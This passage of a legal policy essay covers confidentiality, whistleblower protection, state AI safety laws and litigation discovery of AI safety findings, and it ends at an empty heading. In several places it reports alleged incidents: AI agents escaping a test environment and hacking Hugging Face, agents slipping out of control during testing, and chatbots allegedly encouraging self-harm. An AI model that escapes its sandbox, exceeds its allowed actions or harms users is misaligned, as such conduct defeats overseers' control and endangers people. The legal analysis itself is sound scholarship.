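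A company may also want secrecy because the finding is embarrassing, or because customers and regulators would react badly to it. Those reactions could cost it a great deal of money, but they are a poor basis for a trade-secret claim. The law requires that the information have value because others who could exploit it don't have it. *Monsanto* involved safety data, but those data were valuable because a rival could have used them to get its own pesticide approved without paying for the studies. A rival can't similarly use test results for one company's AI model in place of testing its own.

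The best counter-argument is that capability levels reveal research progress. A developer that learns that a competitor's unreleased model has made a large jump in biology knows the jump is possible, and can move staff and computing power towards it. It may also guess when the competitor will release the model. Something similar happened in September 2024, when OpenAI announced its o1 model and published charts showing that accuracy rose as the model spent longer reasoning. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning, partly for competitive advantage, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. DeepSeek may have been pursuing this approach anyway, but the charts gave OpenAI's rivals evidence that it was worth funding.

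This argument is somewhat persuasive for detailed scores on an unreleased model. Results showing how performance rose during training would reveal more and might well qualify as a trade secret. The argument is weaker for a statement that the model crossed a risk threshold, from which rivals could learn much less. It also applies mainly to publication. A trustee who has no connection to a rival and reads the scores under a confidentiality agreement does not give any competitor a head start.

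Some material should remain restricted even if it has no commercial value. For example, a transcript that shows exactly how a novice overcame a laboratory problem could help an attacker. A company can withhold that transcript from an advisor who doesn't need it, and should give public safety as the reason.

### Whistleblowers under federal law

Federal law protects some disclosures that break a confidentiality agreement. Under the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, an individual is not liable under trade-secret law for revealing a secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local official if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The individual may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal.

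The immunity extends to any individual, so an evaluator's employee or an unpaid council member could rely on it. Under the U.S. Code, companies must give notice of it in their confidentiality agreements with employees and with individual contractors and consultants. A company that leaves out the notice cannot recover the extra damages or its lawyers' fees if it later sues the person who signed the agreement. A standard advisor agreement should therefore contain the notice, and any clause that forbids all disclosure is risky.

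The immunity may not cover an advisor who reports only that a model is dangerous, because a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law. It doesn't cover telling a journalist or another researcher. It also doesn't cover telling the UK AI Security Institute, because the listed officials are all American. The text refers only to liability under trade-secret law, so a company might still try to sue for breach of contract.

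### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a risk framework and follow it, publish summaries of their test results, and state how far outside evaluators took part in the assessments. The text of the law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) allows them to put the summaries in a system card.

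Developers may redact the published documents where necessary to protect their trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This makes it harder for them to invent a justification later, because the attorney general could seek the original in an enforcement case. The law gives no advisor a right to read the unredacted text, but outside reviewers can check redactions if the company agrees, as METR did for Anthropic.

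Martinez (2025), in a law review at American University, worries about the secrets of a developer's partners. Developers often license data or tests from other companies under confidentiality agreements. SB 53 permits redactions to protect the developer's own trade secrets, but it is less clear that this includes an evaluator's test questions. Martinez also points out that the right to redact applies only to published documents. The law protects reports to the state by keeping them confidential.

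Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. The office must limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public requests under the state's open-records law, but the exemption does not mention lawsuits. Officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first seriously consider trade secrets and security.

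The law does not require the company to report the uplift trial's finding as a critical safety incident, because nobody has been hurt and the model did not deceive its developer. The company can also give the model to an evaluator before release without triggering the duty to publish, because the law does not count access for evaluation as deployment. Once the company releases the model, though, it must publish a summary of the result. It would then be awkward to claim that the bare finding was a trade secret, and a redaction that left the summary materially misleading could break the law's separate ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation.

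SB 53 also stops developers from using contracts to silence certain employees. An employee responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Unlike the federal immunity, this protection does not require a suspected violation of law. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The independent director in the example would therefore receive these reports, but the trustee would have to ask for them.

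The protection also does not extend to trustees, council members or contracted evaluators. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had reduced the number of eligible employees and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report legal violations.

Critics also doubt that the state can check what companies publish. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, leaving the attorney general to rely on tips and news reports. Supporters see the law as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes an approach in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and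 government bodies verify their claims. It calls for California to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and may soon become stricter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it after OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 had not covered that incident. Governor Gavin Newsom set up a working group in September to propose changes within two months.

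Anthropic told California Governor Gavin Newsom in October that outside safety auditors should work inside leading AI companies. Companies would pay into a state-run fund instead of paying the auditors directly (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*). OpenAI also supported placing auditors inside companies. If California adopts the idea, auditors could have a right to see trade secrets that companies now share with them voluntarily, and the state would have to decide what duty of confidence the auditors owe.

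### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the final version (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Amendments brought its redaction rules close to those in California's SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from the documents they publish, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the original text for five years. A company can therefore prepare much the same redacted document for both states.

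New York's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident is shorter than California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) puts it at 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and are exempt from the public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The office opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

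Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Each additional state that receives a confidential report has to protect it. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would help officials compare incidents across companies, but trustees and council members would still depend on the company for access.

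### Confidentiality under Article 78 in the European Union

Since August 2, 2025, Article 78 of the EU AI Act has required the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work, must secure what they collect, and must delete it once they no longer need it. They can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if those regulators have agreed to adequate confidentiality arrangements.

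The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and assess serious risks. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 cover the documents that the Commission obtains under those duties, expressly including trade secrets. So a developer cannot refuse a valid request merely because the file contains secrets, but the officials who read it must by law keep those secrets confidential. An advisor chosen by the company has no role in applying the Act, so the company needs an ordinary contract to bind the advisor to confidentiality.

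Article 78 also preserves an exception in the EU's trade-secrets directive for people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. The exception does not limit them to telling officials or lawyers, so it could be broader than the American immunity. However, a finding that a model is dangerous would not by itself prove wrongdoing.

### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

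The main court case testing AI companies' secrecy claims against a disclosure law is about training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The law lists twelve topics for the summary, including the datasets' sources and size, how the developer processed them, and whether they include copyrighted material. It took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers models released since 2022.

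xAI sued on December 29, 2025, calling AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. It argued that the state was taking its property without compensation and forcing it to speak, and that the law was too vague. In a later motion it objected that the summaries would give competitors a roadmap, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The day after suing, xAI published a short summary of its own that, it said, revealed no secrets.

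On March 4, 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), Bernal accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI had written mostly in general terms about the AI industry. The company had not alleged that its datasets were unique or differed meaningfully in size from its competitors', or that it cleaned its data in a distinctive way. Companies in the Ninth Circuit have to identify a trade secret precisely enough to distinguish it from general knowledge in the field.

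The free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products, so he applied a less demanding test than xAI wanted. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, since California might be demanding more than it needs, but that was not enough to suspend the law.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026. In its written reply, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. California responded that xAI had still not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The court had not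 ruled by November 28, and the law remains in force.

The property claim has further problems. A commentary from the Institute for Law and AI doubts that anyone has ever persuaded a court that a disclosure rule was automatically a taking of trade secrets. Monsanto partly succeeded because the old pesticide law specifically promised confidentiality. xAI could make a similar argument about models it released before AB 2013 existed, but it would still need to find a comparable promise. For new models, xAI knows about the disclosure rule before it releases them.

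AB 2013 requires publication to everyone, including rivals, so xAI has a much stronger complaint about competition than a company asked to share an assessment with a council member who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Bernal still wanted xAI to be specific, and a company that tells its trustee an assessment contains trade secrets should likewise be able to identify the pages that contain them and hand over the rest.

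### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI

Companies also enforce confidentiality through employment decisions such as firing, which may not require them to prove that anything was a trade secret. In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its team working on how to control future superhuman AI. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported at the time that the company had fired him for allegedly leaking information.

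In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to human-level AI. He said he had checked it for sensitive material before sharing it with three outside researchers for feedback, and he regarded such sharing as normal at the company. According to him, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, a timescale he considered already public.

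He also described an earlier dispute over a memo he had written, which warned that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning for sending it. He said OpenAI later told him the memo was the reason it fired him instead of warning him again.

OpenAI told *The New York Times* in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal, and that it disagreed with how he described its security. It also said it had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. No court appears to have examined the two accounts.

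If Aschenbrenner is right about the document, the planning date would probably not qualify as a trade secret, because rivals already had the information. OpenAI could still have had a confidentiality policy that covered it. American employers can generally dismiss people for breaking such a policy, even if the information has no commercial value. A researcher who consults an outside expert therefore risks dismissal as well as a trade-secret lawsuit.

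SB 53 did not exist in 2024, and it would probably not protect the same disclosure now, because its list of permitted recipients does not include outside researchers. Warning the board is closer to what the law protects, but the employee would have to show that a director counted as a person with authority over him, and that he had reasonable cause to believe the weak security created a catastrophic risk.

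## Whether safety findings become evidence in liability suits

A confidentiality agreement with an advisor can protect a trade secret, but a plaintiff can still demand a safety report in discovery. Suppose the company in the running example releases its model before the new filter is ready, someone uses the model to make a biological weapon, and the victims sue. The testers' report is probably not privileged, so the company would have to hand it over, most likely under a protective order.

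### What the report would prove

To win a negligence claim, the victims must show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a harm it could have foreseen. Companies often say they could not have foreseen the harm. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Although a company rarely knows what a particular user intends, the testers' report would show that it had what lawyers call notice, meaning it knew its model could help a novice with one step in making a weapon.

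Notice also matters in a claim for failure to warn. In California, the plaintiff must show that the maker of a product knew of the risk, or could have known of it from the best scientific knowledge of the time, a standard the state's supreme court set in an asbestos case, *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp.* (1991). A dated internal report makes the maker's knowledge easy to prove. These claims suit users harmed by a chatbot better than victims of a biological attack, because those victims never used the model and a warning label would only tell attackers what it can do.

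The victims could also claim that the model's design was defective. Under another California case, *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978), they would first have to show that the design caused their injuries. The company would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. A jury can consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. The testers' advice to wait for a new filter would help the victims here, especially if the filter was nearly ready.

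Courts have not settled whether these design rules cover AI models, because product liability law applies to products, not services. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In a suit against Character.AI, a federal court in Florida treated the company's chatbot as a product because the claims were about specific design features.

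A safety finding could hurt a company most by supporting a claim for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. California allows them when there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a corporation, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in that conduct or approved it. A finding that never left the testing team therefore creates less risk of punitive damages than one the chief executive read before approving the release.

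The classic example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank of its Pinto could rupture when another vehicle hit the car from behind at about 20 miles per hour. Changes costing $15.30 a car would have made the tank much safer, but managers went ahead without them. The tests proved that Ford knew about the danger and could have built a safer car. A jury awarded a badly burned teenager about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

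The report would not prove causation. The victims would still need evidence that the attacker used the model and that its help made a difference, and the attacker's chat logs would be more useful for showing this than a study of other people.

The jury might not see everything the company hands over. In federal court, a report that employees write as part of their job is usually admissible against their employer, but a judge can exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, plaintiffs also cannot use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. A company can therefore install a better filter after an attack without conceding that the old one was inadequate. The rule does not cover tests run before the attack, and many courts do not apply it to a company's investigation afterwards.

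### How the report could help the company

Negligence law requires reasonable care, so a company can lose control of a risk and still win the lawsuit. If the company had delayed the release, installed the new filter and repeated the trial, and the group with the model had then done no better than the group with only the internet, the original report would be the first document in a record of responsible behaviour. National Law Review expects companies with thorough, documented and repeated safety testing to be in a much better position than companies without it.

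Companies already use their own records to defend themselves. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT coached him. OpenAI replied that his chat history showed the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also said he had told ChatGPT that he had suicidal thoughts years before he started using it.

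A record of fixing dangers helps a company less against a design defect claim, where the jury looks mainly at the product rather than the maker's care. But it is still a strong defense against punitive damages, because it is hard to argue that a company consciously disregarded a danger it spent three months fixing.

If the company presents the second trial to the jury, it can hardly argue that the first is irrelevant. If it filed only favourable summaries and left the bad results with its lawyers, its records would look selective, even if privilege kept those results out of court.

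### What sharing adds

None of the evidence so far depends on an outsider having seen the report, since plaintiffs can demand it either way.

The private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, came to light in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) notes. On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give portions of it to the newspapers and authors suing over copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

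Sharing findings does increase the risk in some ways. A plaintiff can subpoena each recipient directly for their copy and any notes. An evaluator might have kept a draft with blunter wording than the final version, or might remember a meeting differently from the company's managers. The company's lawyers can't prepare an independent trustee for a deposition as they would an employee. But the extra copies add little risk for a company that keeps its own, and once a company expects a lawsuit, it must keep the relevant documents. If it destroys electronic records to deprive the other side of them, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company.

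An outside adviser's reply is the most important addition to the internal report. The report might say that novices did better with the model by some margin, which managers could interpret in several ways. If a biologist on the advisory council writes back that releasing the model would be reckless, managers can no longer say that nobody explained what the margin meant. Victims could use the letter to prove that the company had received a warning, although it would be hearsay if they used it to prove that the model was dangerous.

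OpenAI came close to creating this kind of evidence. Its *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes a council of eight outside experts, set up in October 2025 to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The advisors warned that users could become unhealthily dependent on the chatbot and that minors would almost certainly gain access. One member said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach", citing suicides by people attached to ChatGPT.

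OpenAI's age checks at one point mistook minors for adults about 12 percent of the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* puts the number of underage weekly users at about 100 million, so the error could have given millions of them access to the erotic mode. OpenAI kept working on the feature after its advisors' warning, then postponed it indefinitely while saying it was still coming.

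If OpenAI launched adult mode without better age checks and a 15-year-old came to harm, the council's objection would be nearly ideal evidence of notice. OpenAI chose the experts on the council, and they identified the danger and predicted who would be hurt. No court has considered the objection, and the public knows of it only through the Journal's reporting. If OpenAI never launches the feature, or launches it with age checks that work, the objection would be evidence that the company listened to its advisors.

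Memos written for directors can also end up in litigation. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's case, his lawyers questioned OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever about a 52-page memo he had written for the company's independent directors in 2023 about the conduct of its chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever had sent it as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak, but the lawyers had obtained it.

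### What the suits have brought out so far

No plaintiff appears to have put an AI company's biological-weapons assessment before a jury. Most of the injury suits are about suicide, delusions and children's safety. Most are also at an early stage, so the claims below about what companies knew are allegations unless a court has ruled on them.

The largest group of suits is in California. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, and stayed them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Raine family's complaint relies on OpenAI's own monitoring, which it alleges flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. Plaintiffs in the coordinated cases also allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety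 testing. National Law Review expects them to request internal safety evaluations and red-teaming records.

The ChatGPT product liability cases in San Francisco are still at an early stage. In August 2026 the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the plaintiffs' choice of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No public order in those cases appears to require OpenAI to produce its safety evaluations. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a federal suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, so that suit can proceed separately.

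Several of the families that had sued Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle with the company and Google on undisclosed terms. A settlement before trial usually keeps discovery material out of public view, but state governments have continued to put pressure on the company. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that a less redacted version of Kentucky's complaint became public in October, with details of conversations in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve or harm themselves.

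Character.AI filed for bankruptcy a few days later. State attorneys general told the court that the company had marketed its product as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). Bankruptcy can also lead to the disclosure of a company's legal files, because the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Weintraub* (1985) that a court-appointed trustee running the company can waive its privilege.

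State suits against OpenAI rely heavily on warnings about its products. When Florida sued in June 2026, its attorney general said that OpenAI and Sam Altman had "ignored internal and external safety warnings", according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Eight more states sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that cite whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs to argue that OpenAI should have known its products were dangerous. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

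California's suit over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the closest case to one involving a dangerous-capability assessment. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards during such experiments. Removing safeguards is normal in capability testing, but a jury could find it alarming if nobody explained the reason. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

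The dispute over documents began before the suit. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve everything relating to the attack. California served an investigative subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state complains that OpenAI gave it only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages the company had sent to outsiders. If that is accurate, sharing those messages made them easier to obtain, but the state went to court partly to get the internal details.

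A company can't avoid notice of a danger by keeping its test results private if its executives discuss that danger in public. In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco, seeking a court order but no damages. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a long list of public statements, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Such general statements are weaker evidence than a test of a particular model, but plaintiffs can get them without a subpoena.

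Musk's case is about whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable mission, not about an injury. A federal judge sent it to a jury trial in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). It matters for safety findings mainly because evidence from one lawsuit can end up in another. In May, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs the depositions of Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive from the Musk litigation, according to MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* (2026). An assessment that a company hands over in one family's case could reach other families and state governments in the same way.

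Judges have generally dealt with sensitive material by controlling access to it. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes a January 2025 order in which a federal judge in California required OpenAI to produce a complete training dataset. AI developers were arguing at the time that such discovery would expose trade secrets. In the New York copyright litigation, OpenAI had to produce 20 million chat logs with users' identities removed. National Law Review concludes that courts expect parties to use safeguards like these instead of withholding material entirely.

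### When ignorance costs less

A company that will have to disclose its safety findings may decide not to do the research. The law professor Wendy Wagner made this argument about chemicals and medical products in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997). People who say a product made them ill must usually prove that it can cause their illness. If nobody has studied its long-term effects, they can't prove this, and they lose. A manufacturer that does the research may give future plaintiffs their best evidence. Wagner therefore proposed requiring manufacturers that skipped basic testing to prove that their products did not cause the harm.

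An example with invented figures shows how the incentive works. A model has a 10 percent chance of having a serious hazard, which would cause $500 million of harm if the company left it alone. A $1 million test reliably finds the hazard, and a $20 million fix cuts the harm to $50 million. If the harm happens, there is a 30 percent chance that a court makes the company pay for it. If the company knew about the hazard and did nothing, that chance rises to 80 percent and punitive damages double what it owes.

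| What the company does | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Does not test | 10% × 500 × 30% | 15 |
| Tests, and fixes any hazard | 1 + (10% × 20) + (10% × 50 × 30%) | 4.5 |
| Tests, does not fix, and the court sees the report | 1 + (10% × 1,000 × 80%) | 81 |
| Tests, does not fix, and the report stays hidden | 1 + (10% × 500 × 30%) | 16 |

When the likely fix is cheap, such as a better filter that takes a few weeks to build, testing is clearly the company's best choice, even though it knows that plaintiffs could get the report in discovery.

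The result changes once the fix costs more than 125. Testing and fixing costs the company 2.5 plus a tenth of the price of the fix, so above that price not testing is cheaper. For society as a whole, testing and fixing remains worthwhile until the fix costs 440, because it prevents harm that the company would often not have to pay for. If the fix costs between 125 and 440, a company that cares only about its own costs therefore won't run the test that would reveal the need for it. Retraining a model or delaying its release for six months could easily fall in that range.

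The cost of knowing about a hazard and doing nothing, 81, explains why lawyers are so nervous about unfixed findings. It also shows that disclosure puts strong pressure on a company that has already run the test to fix what it found. The company would pay up to 785 for the fix if it knew a court would see the report, but only up to 135 if it could hide the report. Secrecy reduces the cost of doing nothing from 81 to 16, which is only 1 more than the cost of not testing at all.

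That argument against hiding reports is weaker than it sounds, because companies seldom know the price of a fix before they test. Suppose it is equally likely to be 20 or 400. If a court would see the report, testing has an expected cost of 23.5, because the company would feel obliged to make even the expensive fix. Not testing has an expected cost of 15, so the company doesn't test. If the report stayed hidden, the expected cost of testing would fall to 10.25. The company would then test and make the cheap fix when that was enough, which is better than not testing. People who want to restrict findings are right that exposure can discourage testing, at least where the law lets a company choose not to test.

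A legal duty to test removes much of the benefit of not knowing about hazards. If skipping a required test raised the chance of liability from 30 to 80 percent, without doubling the damages, not testing would cost 40, and the company would test and pay up to 375 for a fix. If regulators could ensure that every company tested, and courts could see the reports, that limit would rise to 785. This is more than the harm a fix prevents, so very harsh punishment for unfixed hazards could make companies spend too much. If testing were required but the reports were hidden from courts, the limit would fall to 135, because the company would have little reason to fix the hazards it found.

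American law already imposes part of a duty to test. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they must test their products. Many courts, however, treat failure to test as part of a design or warning claim rather than as a separate claim. California's SB 53 also makes it harder for large AI developers to skip tests they promised in their published risk frameworks. Neither rule specifies how thorough the testing must be, and a company could benefit almost as much from a weak test that finds nothing as from not testing at all.

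AI companies also find it harder to stay ignorant of their products' dangers than chemical companies did. A plaintiff can use chat logs to show a model's replies to a user, without needing the company's research, and outsiders can test a model soon after its release. A company that never checked for a danger its competitors routinely test for would struggle to convince a jury that nobody could have known about it.

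The prospect of a lawsuit gives companies a fairly good reason to test for harms they could afford to pay for, but a much weaker one to test for the worst harms, such as a model helping to cause a pandemic, because a company can't pay more than it has. If the company in the example could pay no more than 100, ignorance would cost it only 3, so even the cheap fix, at 4.5, would not be worth it. As Irreplaceable Education Fund points out, Anthropic warned investors in a November 2026 filing that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

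## What happens to safety research when lawyers direct it

A company that tests its models can put lawyers in charge of the work, as Eichen and colleagues advise. Critics say this protects the company and leaves the people who are supposed to oversee it with less information. No published study has examined whether this happens inside AI companies. The best evidence comes from investigations of cyberattacks and from Meta's research on teenagers who use Facebook and Instagram.

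### Investigations of cyberattacks

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) and *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draw on the same 69 interviews, which were held between 2020 and 2022 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes each. The researchers interviewed 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators, 16 people in insurance and five others, including regulators. They reached 70 percent of the law firms that worked with more than two cyber insurers. In the second stage, they asked 23 lawyers in detail how they handle investigations after a breach.

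All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage the investigators to write a final report, and about half usually told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report less than one time in 20, because it would have to record every mistake the client had made. Many of the lawyers blamed the courts for ordering companies such as Capital One to hand over their breach reports. One lawyer had a written report in about three out of four cases before the Capital One ruling, and in at most one out of four after it.

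Some lawyers would allow a written report if the company had been well protected and attackers got in anyway, but not if its security had been terrible or it was likely to be sued. A company was therefore least likely to have a written account of its worst failures, which it most needed to learn from.

Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. One described a client who receives nine suggestions, adopts three, and then suffers a second attack that one of the other six would have stopped. A plaintiff could use the list to show negligence. Such a list can also weaken the claim to privilege, as Clark Hill found. Most lawyers preferred to give recommendations orally or in slides. Investigators objected that staff leave, that lawyers garble technical advice, and that nobody can read out 7,000 network addresses over the phone. They also said that security managers have a harder time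 getting money for repairs without a document to show.

When lawyers did allow a report, nearly all of them helped write it. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want the report to call a particular server vulnerable.

Few people then got to read the technical report. Most lawyers kept strategic discussions to a small group of decision-makers, and the employees who knew the network best often had to leave calls after answering questions. Outsiders got less information. One of the largest American cyber insurers saw a technical report in fewer than 5 percent of its claims, and one regulator had mostly stopped asking for them.

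In their defence, the lawyers said that early theories about an attack are often wrong. At one company, the chief executive blamed the IT director's computer until timestamps showed that the break-in had started earlier. They also said that some recommendations are boilerplate or a pitch for the investigator's other products. Most of the lawyers did not think clients were less likely to act on spoken advice, but a sizeable minority did.

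These interviews are good evidence of what lawyers do, because the lawyers described unflattering habits of their own. They are weaker evidence of the harm, because the complaints came mostly from investigators, who have a commercial interest in writing reports, and the researchers did not measure whether companies without reports were hacked more often or recovered more slowly. Woods and colleagues doubted that their interviewees could isolate such effects, and found the overall impact of lawyers hard to judge because lawyers also manage the project and advise on whom to notify. The sample was largely American and may have missed people who did not want to talk. Schwarcz and colleagues add that interviews can't establish how common a practice is.

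*Cyber Incident Response*, a June 2026 article by the law firm Greenberg Traurig on Mondaq, still suggests hiring investigators through a three-way contract with a lawyer to help preserve privilege.

A dangerous-capability assessment is more like the security checks that companies run before anyone has attacked them, where lawyers' involvement had milder effects. Most lawyers accepted that privilege would rarely cover such checks. One told a testing firm whose results were terrible to leave its report in draft. Another removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language". But most of those interviewed thought companies would run the checks anyway, because preventing an attack matters more than avoiding an awkward document. Woods and colleagues concluded that lawyers usually made only superficial changes at this stage. If AI companies behave the same way, outside advisors should worry more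 about lawyers softening reports than about companies skipping tests.

The interviews also cast doubt on the proposal by Eichen and colleagues to run a business test and a legal test side by side, as Target did after its breach. The vast majority of the lawyers said double investigations were uncommon. Target had a second one because the payment card companies required it. If no outside party requires the ordinary report, a company may be tempted to pay only for the lawyers' version.

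### Meta's research on teenagers

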